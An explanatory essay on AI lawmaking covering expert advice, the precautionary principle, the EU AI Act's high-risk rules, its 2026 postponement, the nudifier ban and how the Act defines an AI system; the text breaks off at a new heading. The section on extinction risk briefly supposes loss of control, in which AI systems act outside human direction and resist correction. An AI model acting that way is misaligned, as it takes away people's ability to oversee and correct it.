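# Expert advice and precaution in the drafting of AI laws

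## How AI laws are drafted, and what precaution means in law

AI laws are statutes and regulations that set duties for the people and companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence. The European Union adopted a broad one, the AI Act, in 2024. In 2025, California enacted SB 53, a narrower statute on the most capable models. Lawmakers in the US Congress, Brazil and China have worked on their own. Few of the politicians who vote on AI laws have a technical background, and the science of testing AI systems is new, so drafting depends heavily on outside advice.

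Expert advice is hardest to use when the harm has not happened yet. Some supporters of AI laws argue that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction, and a legislature cannot wait for such disasters to occur before it acts. Since the 1970s, environmental and health lawyers have worked on the related problem of how to act on a serious threat before scientists agree about it. Their answer, the precautionary principle, is now also used in arguments about AI.

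### From a problem to a statute

A bill starts with someone's account of a problem. In the EU, with few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. For a major proposal, its staff set out the problem formally in an impact assessment, which compares policy options and gives the evidence for the one chosen. In Congress or the California legislature, any member can introduce a bill, and the account of the problem may be only a few paragraphs of "findings" at the top of the text. Experts can influence a law most at this stage because nobody has committed to any wording. A government can appoint a group of outside experts, as the Commission did for AI in 2018, or ask scientists it employs. The Commission has the Joint Research Centre for that purpose, and Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment until it ended the office's funding in 1995.

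Congress and California both employ lawyers who turn a member's wishes into statutory language, but members often bring proposed language with them. Advocacy groups, companies and law professors write model bills, and a legislator can sponsor one almost unaltered. Brazil's Senate asked a commission of jurists to prepare an AI bill. Early drafters have an advantage over everyone who comes later, because it is easier to adjust an existing definition than to replace it.

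In a public consultation, the government publishes a draft or a questionnaire and anyone may answer, though in practice an organisation with paid policy staff will answer at greater length than a lone researcher. At hearings, legislators choose the witnesses and question them in public. Legislators then amend the bill. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, each settle their own version, and negotiators reconcile the two in closed meetings known as trilogues. Outside experts can still influence these talks, mainly when a negotiator trusts them enough to call them. In the United States, a bill that passes also needs the signature of the president or governor, so supporters and opponents may have to persuade one person at the last moment.

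Much remains undecided after a law is adopted. Agencies issue guidance on what its words mean, and the AI Act leaves much technical detail to standards bodies, private organisations whose committees write specifications for industry. A company that follows the officially recognised standards is presumed to comply with the law. In *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, Amodio argues that the decisive choices have therefore moved from legislative debate to standard-setting, where committees settle whose expertise counts and which harms the rules will recognise. Amodio worries about capture, meaning influence that leads lawmakers or regulators to serve a private interest, because industry priorities could end up in the standards as if they were neutral technical requirements.

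### Facts, words and acceptable risk

Experts do three different jobs in the drafting of AI laws, sometimes in the same meeting. The first is to establish facts, such as how often a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants or whether a chatbot can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The second is to choose legal words and thresholds. Several laws and bills identify frontier models, the most capable models of their time, by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An engineer can tell a legislator how closely compute tracks capability and roughly how many companies a given threshold would cover. The third job is to judge what the law ought to do, including whether it should cover three companies or thirty, which engineering knowledge alone can't settle.

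That last question is already part of the remaining job, judging which risks are acceptable. Two people can agree on the odds of an accident and still disagree about allowing the activity because one would profit from it and the other lives nearby, and more data will not resolve their disagreement. Amodio recounts that in 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg called such questions "trans-science", meaning questions that one can put to science but that science cannot answer. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) called the choice of an acceptable level of risk "an eminently political responsibility".

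A dispute about animal feed tested that division in court. In December 1998 the Council withdrew the authorisation of four antibiotics used to speed livestock growth. Doctors used the same antibiotics on people, which raised fears that resistance would develop in animals and spread to humans. After Denmark banned one of the four, virginiamycin, the Commission had asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition about the drug. The committee had replied that it posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. The Council withdrew the authorisation anyway. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued, and so did Alpharma, which made another of the four.

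Both companies lost in September 2002. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains that the EU's Court of First Instance treated the committee as an advisory body whose members had scientific standing but "neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities". The members could describe the risk, but the political institutions had to decide whether to accept it. An institution may disregard a scientific opinion, but it must explain why, and its reasons must be of at least the same scientific level as the opinion.

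In practice, the jobs overlap more than the court's account suggests. Paskalev (2012) complains that regulators who call their decisions "science-based" end up deferring to obscure scientific bodies with even less legitimacy than the regulators themselves. Values also influence the science. When toxicologists set a safe daily intake for a chemical, they include a safety factor whose size depends partly on how careful they want to be. The European Commission accepted this prudence as a normal part of scientific advice, and asked only that officials know about it and keep it separate from their own decision to take precautions.

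### The precautionary principle and its sources

German lawmakers developed the precautionary principle in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "foresight principle", while preparing air-pollution legislation. *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a research paper for the European Parliament, traces its spread into nearly every international environmental treaty. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

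This rule is modest because it removes only one excuse for delay. A government may still delay on other grounds, such as cost, and states must apply the rule only "according to their capabilities". Article 191 of the EU's treaty, in its consolidated text (European Union, 2012), goes further by making the precautionary principle a basis of environmental policy, but it is vaguer because it doesn't define the principle. It does require the EU to take account of the available scientific data and the potential benefits and costs of acting or not acting.

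The European Commission tried to fill the gap in 2000 with legally non-binding guidelines. Officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect. Scientists then evaluate it as completely as they can, stating the degree of uncertainty at each stage where possible. If the evaluation cannot settle the size of the risk but gives reasonable grounds for concern, how to respond is a political decision. Officials may do nothing, fund research, warn the public, or regulate. A government that regulates should compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, treat comparable cases alike, and review the rule as the science develops. Its measures should be proportionate to the level of protection it has chosen and should not aim at zero risk. A total ban may be disproportionate in some cases but the only possible response in others. A precautionary rule is provisional because new findings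 can end it, but it needs no fixed expiry date and may stay in force for as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk too high for society to accept.

Under the guidelines, officials should take due account of a view that only a minority of scientists hold, provided that the minority has recognised credibility and standing. This is directly relevant to subjects on which experts disagree, such as extinction from AI.

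Lawyers and philosophers usually sort versions of the principle into weak and strong. The standard weak example is the Rio wording. The usual strong example is the statement in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on at a meeting convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network, an American advocacy group. The Wingspread statement applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, while Rio requires a threat of serious or irreversible damage. It calls for precautionary measures, while Rio only removes an objection to them. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity rather than on the public.

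Applied to AI, the weak version would support a duty to test a new model and report the results even though nobody has proved that such models cause disasters. The strong version points towards licensing, where a developer could not release a model until it had shown that the model is safe. Bourguignon describes an intermediate reading, in which uncertainty justifies action but does not require it. Ahteensuu, in *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle*, finds the weak–strong distinction too ambiguous to be a useful tool. The Commission's guidelines mix the two versions, since they allow a government to put the burden of proof on a producer in a particular case but do not make this a general rule. Producers of some products already bear the burden under ordinary law. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the guidelines, lists medicines, pesticides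 and food additives.

It is uncertain whether any of this binds legislators drafting an AI law. The treaty article concerns the environment. EU courts have since declared precaution a general principle of EU law and extended it to public health and safety, but Amodio finds that its application is highly variable and that it is not settled which technologies qualify. Amodio also describes digital regulation as typically following innovation, whereas environmental law tries to prevent harm before it occurs. Legislators in Washington and Sacramento have no comparable treaty article and can accept or reject precaution as an argument. This difference does not mean that Europeans are more cautious regulators in general. OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* reviews comparative research and finds no consistent national styles, because the differences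 depend on the particular risk.

### Evidence-based regulation

The rival position in AI debates, called evidence-based regulation, holds that burdensome rules should rest on demonstrated harms or well-supported predictions. Taken literally, this need not conflict with precaution, since the Commission's guidelines also start from a scientific evaluation. The two positions differ on how much evidence a legislature needs before it may impose such rules, and scholars remain divided on this.

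People also disagree about what counts as evidence. In medicine, evidence-based policy has often meant relying on randomised controlled trials. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, judged the science of AI too immature for that standard and took evidence to mean systematic analysis more broadly, including the history of other technologies. It also recommended policies that generate evidence. These evidence-gathering rules impose duties such as disclosure, testing or incident reporting, and mainly produce information for later decisions. Similarly, the Commission wanted precautionary measures in 2000 to assign responsibility for producing the missing science. People who disagree about precaution can sometimes support the same evidence-gathering rule.

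### Two ways to be wrong

A legislature acting under uncertainty can err by restricting something that turns out to be harmless (a false positive) or by permitting something that turns out to be harmful (a false negative). Leaded petrol was a false negative. Drivers burned it from the 1920s into the 1990s, and scientists have since linked children's exposure to lead to brain damage and cognitive disorders. Most of the histories in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) are also false negatives, in which early warnings did not lead to preventive action.

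False positives are harder to find, or at least harder to agree on. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that other writers had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false positive only if a regulator had acted and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases qualified: the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of American maize. About a third of the 88 involved real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain or in dispute. They conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced.

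Four out of 88 is weak evidence of how often precaution misfires. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier publication of the same count labelled many risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating a reported statistical association as a known cause. The cases also came mostly from a handful of works that alleged over-regulation, so they are not a representative sample of precautionary rules. False positives can also do serious harm, as when the swine flu measures of 1976 led to some deaths.

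Refusing a technology can also carry large risks, which makes it harder to say which option is the cautious one. The OECD gives the example of nuclear power, which opponents had resisted as a precaution against accidents and long-lived waste. Operators opened 409 reactors in the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident and only 194 in the three decades after it. The OECD asks whether, given what scientists now know about climate change, precaution would still favour avoiding nuclear power or would instead favour using it. Supporters of rapid AI development can similarly argue that restricting AI risks delaying medicines or losing productivity.

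### When the harm is extinction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In AI debates, the scenario behind it is often loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Both of the approaches above have difficulty with such a risk. Nobody can point to past cases to demonstrate the harm in advance, so a strict requirement for demonstrated harm would rule out any action. The Commission's version of precaution relies on periodic review, which is impossible if a mistake leaves nobody to carry it out. Amodio describes the general difficulty, which risk analysts call a "zero-infinity" problem because the probability seems close to zero and the damage has no limit. Some theorists would apply the precautionary principle only to these cases. The OECD cites 2014 work by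 Nassim Taleb and colleagues that limits the principle to possible ruin and leaves everything else to ordinary risk management.

The feed-additive judgments illustrate the legal difficulty well, although they concern a far smaller danger. According to Segnana, the court did not require conclusive evidence that the risk was real or make the institutions wait for the harm to appear, but it refused to accept a measure founded on "mere conjecture". Much of the dispute about AI and extinction is over whether the present evidence amounts to more than conjecture. That evidence consists of laboratory tests of AI systems, theoretical arguments and surveys of expert opinion, with no direct observation of the event itself.

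Principles this general decide little on their own, because the same principle can support a reporting duty or a ban. Their effect on a law can be seen only in the details of how it was made: whom the drafters consulted, what evidence those people had, and which words or numbers in the text changed because of them. Later events matter too, because a veto, an amendment or a technical standard could still undo a change that an expert had secured in committee.

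## The EU's high-risk rules and the evidence behind them

Most of the AI Act's strict duties concern high-risk systems. These are either AI systems for listed uses, such as hiring, policing and border control, or safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. Before selling one, a provider must manage its risks, check its training data, make human oversight possible and show that it meets the requirements. The Commission proposed these rules in April 2021 and said they rested on "two years of analysis of evidence and involvement of stakeholders". Legal scholars have since questioned how much that evidence influenced the text. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties before they took effect.

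### The expert group and its red lines

The Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which first met in June 2018. *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* (Grozdanovski and De Cooman, 2023) traces the group's work. The group published draft ethics guidelines that December, took public comments and issued the final version in April 2019. It started from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derived seven requirements from them: human oversight, technical robustness, data governance, transparency, non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. After a trial period in the second half of 2019, it turned the requirements into a checklist that developers could use on their own systems.

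Most of the seven requirements are recognisable in the 2021 proposal. Human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency each became a legal requirement for high-risk systems, and accountability became duties to keep records and run a quality management system. Non-discrimination became mainly a duty to check training data for bias. The Commission left environmental well-being to voluntary codes of conduct. It also reworked the group's definition of AI, which affected how much software the Act would cover.

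Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, thought it had conceded too much before any of this happened. He had helped to draft its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI systems that people can no longer understand or control. In a newspaper article in April 2019, he complained that industry members had objected to the term and that the chair, the former Nokia president Pekka Ala-Pietilä, had asked to drop the word "non-negotiable". The published guidelines listed only "critical concerns". Metzinger called the process "ethics washing", though he considered the guidelines the best available anywhere.

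Two months later, the group moved towards his position by calling for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals in its policy recommendations. The Commission's proposal then prohibited social scoring by public authorities. It left military AI out of its scope and did not ban systems beyond human control, so at most one of those three red lines became law.

### How a use became high-risk

Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on AI in July 2019, while seeking the presidency of the European Commission. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed to limit mandatory rules to high-risk applications. An application would count as high-risk if significant risks were likely both in its sector and in its particular use. Healthcare might be such a sector, for example, but a hospital's appointment-scheduling software would not normally make significant risks likely. The Commission considered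 a few uses, such as recruitment, high-risk in any sector.

The 2021 proposal replaced this test with two routes. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, or is itself such a product. It is also high-risk if its use appears in an annex, which in 2021 covered eight areas:

- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure
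- education
- employment
- access to essential services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- the courts

Within each area, the Commission named particular uses, such as software that filters job applications. Under the proposal, the Commission alone could add uses to the annex later. It would consider how widely people used a system, how much the people affected depended on the result, whether they could reverse the harm, and whether the system had already caused harm or raised serious concern.

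The Commission based its first list of high-risk uses on an external study of harms to safety and fundamental rights, the expert group's conclusions, a literature review and 132 examples of AI use collected by an international standards body. It also used two public consultations, five closed online workshops and a list of sectors and uses from the European Parliament. Parliament's list was longer and included election campaigns, tax, automated driving and waste management. When the Commission asked respondents to the White Paper consultation which uses worried them most, they named several that the annex later included, such as recruitment and predictive policing. They also named autonomous weapons and political disinformation, which were left out.

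It is hard to check how the Commission used this material to make its final selection. Grozdanovski and De Cooman could not obtain the external study or the proceedings of the closed workshops. Outsiders can therefore see what kinds of evidence the Commission had, but often not why it classed one use as high-risk and left out a similar one.

The impact assessment compared five options, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI application. The Commission chose mandatory rules for high-risk systems across all sectors, with voluntary codes for the rest. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks impact assessments before the Commission adopts a proposal. After a meeting in December 2020, the board gave the first version a negative opinion because it found the options poorly explained and the costs unclear. It approved a revised version in March 2021, but still wanted to know why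 the Commission's cost figures differed from those in its own supporting study.

### What the consultations showed

Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2022), in *Of Hypothesis and Facts*, examined the public part of the evidence. They borrowed their approach from the law of evidence, which separates the facts offered as proof from the conclusion they are meant to support. They took the facts from the Commission's consultations and treated the design of the AI Act as the conclusion. They counted the answers to multiple-choice questions, read the Commission's summaries of the free-text answers, and compared both with the proposal.

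The White Paper consultation received 1,216 responses to a questionnaire of 60 questions. About 38% of respondents wanted new legislation, 29% thought existing law might have gaps, and fewer than 3% considered existing law sufficient. When asked whether new compulsory requirements should be limited to high-risk systems, 38% agreed, 27% disagreed and 18% had another opinion. Respondents could also endorse or reject the White Paper's definition of high risk, but the questionnaire did not ask them to propose their own. About 22% endorsed the definition, fewer than 5% rejected it, and 63% gave no answer.

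A later consultation on the planned impact assessment drew 131 comments. By the two scholars' own classification, about 45% of the comments favoured mandatory rules for high-risk systems only, 26% saw non-binding rules as a good start, and 13% wanted a combination. Fewer than 5% saw no need for a new instrument.

Grozdanovski and De Cooman conclude from these results that three features of the proposal lacked support in the evidence. The Commission proposed one law for all sectors, although respondents tended to prefer separate rules for each sector in their free-text answers. It also built on the White Paper's definition of high risk, which only a minority of respondents had endorsed. Nothing in the consultations established that AI risks come in the four levels that the Act uses, from minimal to unacceptable. They think the Commission had already settled its policy and used the consultations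 largely to confirm it, but they accept that it followed respondents in concentrating on high-risk systems.

Their suspicion about the order of events is plausible, since von der Leyen had promised a law before anyone answered a questionnaire. The figures are weaker support for it. Among respondents who took a side on the definition, supporters outnumbered opponents by nearly five to one, and the other 63% may have stayed silent out of indifference, confusion or fatigue as easily as dissent. The two scholars give no count for the preference for sectoral rules, which comes from free-text answers, and they had no access to the roughly 450 position papers that respondents attached.

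A more basic problem is that a consultation of this kind mostly collects opinions from people who choose to reply. A fifth of the responses came from Germany and another 13% from Belgium, where many trade associations have their EU offices. Even a unanimous answer would show only what those respondents wanted from a law, not how often hiring software discriminates. The study is therefore better evidence that the Commission discounted its respondents' views than that it ignored evidence of risk. Some of the evidence of risk may be in material that outsiders never saw.

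### Rights in place of measurements

In their 2023 article, Grozdanovski and De Cooman offer an explanation for the thin evidence. EU risk regulation developed around physical harm from chemicals, food and medicines, where a toxicologist can relate a dose to an effect. The AI Act also counts violations of fundamental rights, including discrimination and loss of privacy, as risks. They quote the legal scholar Claudia Quelle, who observed that nobody can set the highest permissible impact on privacy at "2.5 'mg' per data subject per year". They argue that if a risk is a threat to a right, a legislature can derive much of its high-risk list from the rights and from existing EU law, with less need for data.

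Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, find the same pattern across EU digital law, including the data protection regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. They argue that digital law now relies on constitutional values where environmental law relies on science. This changes regulation in three ways. Companies assess many of the risks themselves, whereas a public agency decides whether a medicine may go on sale. They judge effects on rights and democracy, which have no agreed unit of measurement. The law usually responds to a risk by requiring continuing mitigation and reporting, and outright bans are less common.

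They see this as a deliberate response to private power. Technology companies hold the data and know how their systems work, so regulators depend on them for information and use rights as a standard for holding them to account. They also acknowledge that people may suffer serious interference with their rights before an authority steps in, that companies have wide discretion in judging their own risks, and that vague standards make enforcement less predictable.

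The two pairs of scholars seem to disagree about that discretion, but they are mostly looking at different stages. Grozdanovski and De Cooman describe the AI Act as leaving providers very little. The legislature decides which uses are high-risk, and a provider cannot argue that software for screening job applicants belongs in a lower category just because its own tests went well. Once a system is classified as high-risk, however, the provider usually carries out the conformity assessment itself and has to decide what counts as adequate accuracy or an acceptable remaining risk.

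The contrast between science and values can also be exaggerated. An auditor can measure how often a hiring tool rejects women and men with the same qualifications. Lawmakers must still decide how large a difference to tolerate, but toxicologists make a similar judgment when they choose a safety factor. The Commission could have gathered more such measurements and still proposed a rights-based law.

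### Is it precaution?

Vargas and De Gregorio point out that the EU has not formally invoked the precautionary principle in its digital laws of the past decade. They find elements of it in the AI Act's prohibited practices and in its technical threshold for the most capable general-purpose models, but think the overall approach is different.

The high-risk rules meet some of the criteria in the Commission's own guidelines from 2000 but fail an important one. They are graduated, so most AI systems face no new duties, and the Commission can revise the list as knowledge improves. Providers bear the burden of showing compliance before sale. But the guidelines begin with a scientific evaluation, and nothing the Commission published for the high-risk list quite amounts to one. Its expert group had produced ethics guidelines and investment advice, which is different from estimating the likelihood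 of harm.

How much this matters in law is less clear. The feed-additive judgments showed that the EU's courts do not require conclusive proof, but they do expect institutions to rely on the best evidence available. Grozdanovski and De Cooman argue that the proposal did not fully meet this standard, and that the Commission also fell short of its treaty duty to give reasons. The critics' case is weaker because several of the listed harms were already known, and regulating systems that cause known harms is ordinary prevention. In January 2021, for example, the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which tax officials, using a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud.

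The EU put some uses on the high-risk list in response to harms that had occurred, and others because it judged that mistakes would be intolerable, however rare. Like precautionary rules, the list imposes duties before harm occurs, but the Commission arrived at it mostly by reasoning from rights. That method helps little with a danger such as loss of control, where people already agree that the outcome would be terrible but disagree about whether it could happen.

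### What compliance would cost

The evidence on costs received more public scrutiny than the evidence on harm. For the impact assessment, the Commission ordered a study from a team led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. The team estimated that meeting the requirements could cost about €29,000 a year for a single high-risk system, or roughly 17% of the approximately €170,000 it assumed a typical system to be worth. A company with no quality management system would also have to set one up for €193,000 to €330,000, then spend about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

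In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives funding from technology companies, used these figures to estimate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. A small business that deployed one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, roughly the study's highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance.

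Three members of the CEPS team published a correction that September. The 17% overhead applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5–15% of all AI applications, but the think tank had in effect applied it to all AI spending. If a tenth of spending went on high-risk systems, the overhead on all AI spending would be under 2%. The 17% was also a maximum, for a company that did none of the required work already, and many companies test their software and keep records for their own reasons. The cost of a quality management system also fell only on firms without one.

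After the correction, the €31 billion figure no longer stands as an estimate of the Act's cost, though a small firm starting from nothing could still face a large bill. The CEPS team's own figures depended on how many systems would turn out to be high-risk and how much of the work companies already did, and nobody knew either well in 2021. The Commission made more favourable assumptions. Its impact assessment put the maximum compliance cost and administrative burden for companies at €10,000, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). In 2025 the Commission acknowledged that several of its original estimates might be too low.

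### The 2026 postponement

That acknowledgement accompanied the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies were supposed to have official technical standards, known as harmonised standards, to follow by then, but these did not exist. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline since updated, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest were still in development.

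The Commission wanted the duties to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, with final deadlines in case they never were. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that Parliament and the Council rejected that trigger and made the final deadlines the actual start dates. Duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for these fixed dates. This is only weak evidence that its lobbying worked, because the Council also favoured the dates, and both it and CCIA Europe could have taken them from the Commission's draft.

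In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU legislature justified the delay by citing late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and testing bodies, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Anyone can verify the missed deadlines, but there was less evidence for the rest of its case. The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes "technical in nature", and Niestadt notes that some stakeholders disputed this. Its main call for evidence lasted four weeks. Most replies strongly supported simplification in general, but business groups wanted a later start, while NGOs and citizens saw no need for one.

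The Commission estimated that the changes would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. Between €68 million and €204 million of this would come from the new timetable. The largest part, about €223 million, would come from ending companies' duty to ensure that staff understood the AI they used. Parliament and the Council kept a weaker version of that duty, so the real saving may be smaller. All these savings go to businesses. An impact assessment would normally also have considered what job applicants or benefit claimants might lose during sixteen more months without the protections.

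Expert objections had some visible effect on the amendments. Under the Act, a provider whose system operates in a listed area can still conclude that the system is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow or procedural task. The Commission proposed exempting such providers from registering the system in a public database. The EU's data protection authorities, consumer groups, doctors and civil society organisations opposed the change, and the final law keeps registration in a simplified form. It also keeps a "strict necessity" condition on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, as the doctors' association had asked.

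Industry also won changes. Business organisations had complained that manufacturers would face overlapping duties under the AI Act and product-safety law. EUbusiness reports in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) that the final text no longer applies the AI Act directly to machinery and leaves the Commission to add AI requirements under the machinery rules. The legislature also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance.

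Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline.

### The ban on "nudifier" apps

The same law added a prohibition that the Commission had not proposed. The Council put it into its negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament's committees adopted a similar ban five days later. It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Providers may not sell a system intended for this purpose. They also may not sell a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatably produces such material unless they have taken reasonable safety measures, such as filtering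 outputs and training the model to refuse requests. Using a system to produce such material is also illegal.

The European Union said it added the ban because these apps had become widely used since it adopted the AI Act, and because they harm victims, especially women and children. The recitals contain no figures, but legislators were responding to abuse that was already happening, which is the kind of justification advocates of evidence-based regulation ask for. The ban took effect less than nine months after the Council's position. It has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

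Critics of the delay regard the ban as small compensation. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, presented the provisional deal reached in May as a softening of the Act for industry's benefit. The European consumer organisation BEUC had already said that the proposals went far beyond targeted changes, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had called them "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". The delay may also have lasting effects, because a later start exempts more systems. Cuatrecasas notes that systems already on the market when the duties begin must comply fully only if their design later changes significantly.

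Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects from the opposite side. She considers the AI Act overregulation that demands too much of high-risk systems, and dismisses most of the amendments as cosmetic because they postpone those demands without reconsidering them. But neither she nor BEUC accepts that the lack of technical standards was the Act's main problem. Because the dates are now fixed, the duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready, unless the legislature postpones them again.

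## How the EU settled its legal definition of an AI system

The AI Act's bans and its high-risk duties apply to software only if it is an "AI system". In *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, the law firm CMS calls this probably the most important term in the regulation. For example, the Act lists judging whether someone can repay a loan as a high-risk use, so a company that sells a credit-scoring program will have to meet the high-risk duties if the program is an AI system. If it is not, the company has none of these duties, even if the program turns down the same applicants.

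The wording also matters for later laws, because EU legislators tend to reuse definitions. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) gives the example of an AI liability directive that the Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew. The proposal borrowed the AI Act's definition, although it had a different purpose.

### Four tests and three programs

Lawyers want a legal definition of AI to meet four requirements. It should cover the software that causes harm and little else. It should be precise enough for a company to know in advance whether the law covers its product. It should be durable, because programming methods change faster than statutes. Officials and judges should be able to apply it without a long technical inquiry. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whom Trincado Castán cites, proposed similar requirements in 2023 and concluded that no existing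 definition of AI met the most important ones.

It is hard to write a definition that passes all four tests. A list of programming techniques is fairly precise but goes out of date quickly. A description of what AI does lasts longer, but people will disagree about which programs fit it.

Three programs show how successive versions of the EU's definition differ in practice. One is a tax calculator in which a programmer has written every rule by hand. It applies the tax bands to the income a user enters and displays the amount due. Another is a chatbot built on a large language model, which has learned patterns from an enormous amount of text.

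The third program, a credit score based on logistic regression, is the hardest to classify. Logistic regression is a statistical method that is decades old. Here it estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will fail to repay a loan:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, such as income or the number of missed payments, and each *b* is a weight. The formula adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A computer chooses the weights that best fit the records of past borrowers. The formula is then fixed, and a clerk could work out the result on a pocket calculator.

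### From the expert group to a list of techniques

In 2018, the Commission described AI as systems that display "intelligent behaviour" by analysing their environment and acting with some autonomy to achieve goals. The High-Level Expert Group expanded this definition while writing its ethics guidelines. It defined AI systems as software, and possibly hardware, that humans design to pursue a complex goal. Such a system perceives its environment through data, interprets the data, reasons about it and decides on the best action. It can use symbolic rules or learn a numerical model.

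This was a reasonable description for readers of an ethics document, but a judge would struggle to apply it. The tax calculator would probably fall outside it because its goal is simple. Whether the credit score "reasons" depends on how one defines reasoning, and AI researchers disagree about that. Trincado Castán repeats AI researcher Oliviero Stock's remark that a hundred AI researchers would give a hundred different definitions of AI.

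In May 2019, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a definition of an AI system. It covered machine-based systems that can "for a given set of human-defined objectives, make predictions ..." influencing real or virtual environments. The OECD added that such systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. The definition did not use the word "intelligence". The US Congress copied much of its wording into a statute in 2020.

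The Commission also started from the OECD's text, according to Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues, who compared the EU institutions' versions in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 2024. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, lists the article among its own publications, and one of the four authors, Gabriele Mazzini, had worked on the 2021 proposal as a Commission official. These ties make the article good evidence of what the Commission intended, but a less independent assessment of the other institutions' wording.

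In the 2021 proposal, an AI system was "software that is developed with one or more of the techniques and approaches" in an annex. It also had to be able to generate content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans had defined. Annex I listed three groups of techniques:

- machine learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply knowledge that specialists have encoded
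- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

The Commission could amend the list later by a delegated act, a measure that Parliament or the Council can block but not rewrite. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues explain its other departures from the OECD's text. It wrote "software" to match existing EU laws, such as the one on medical devices, and made clear that outputs could include content. It added the list to give companies legal certainty. It aimed to exclude conventional software while still covering older forms of AI that do not learn from data.

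The list did not achieve that aim, mainly because of the statistical group. Almost any program uses some statistics, searching or optimisation. Patrick Glauner, a German professor of AI, warned that virtually every present or future computer program could fall within the Act. In the consultation that followed the proposal, IBM, Intel and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE also called the definition too broad. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence called it too narrow.

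Other critics objected to any list, because developers could escape the law by choosing a technique not on it. The Commission's power to add techniques partly met this objection, although it would usually add them only after companies had adopted them. The list plainly covered the credit score and the chatbot, since both learn from data. The Commission did not mean to cover the tax calculator, but a lawyer could argue that its rules were encoded expert knowledge.

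### The Council's narrower text

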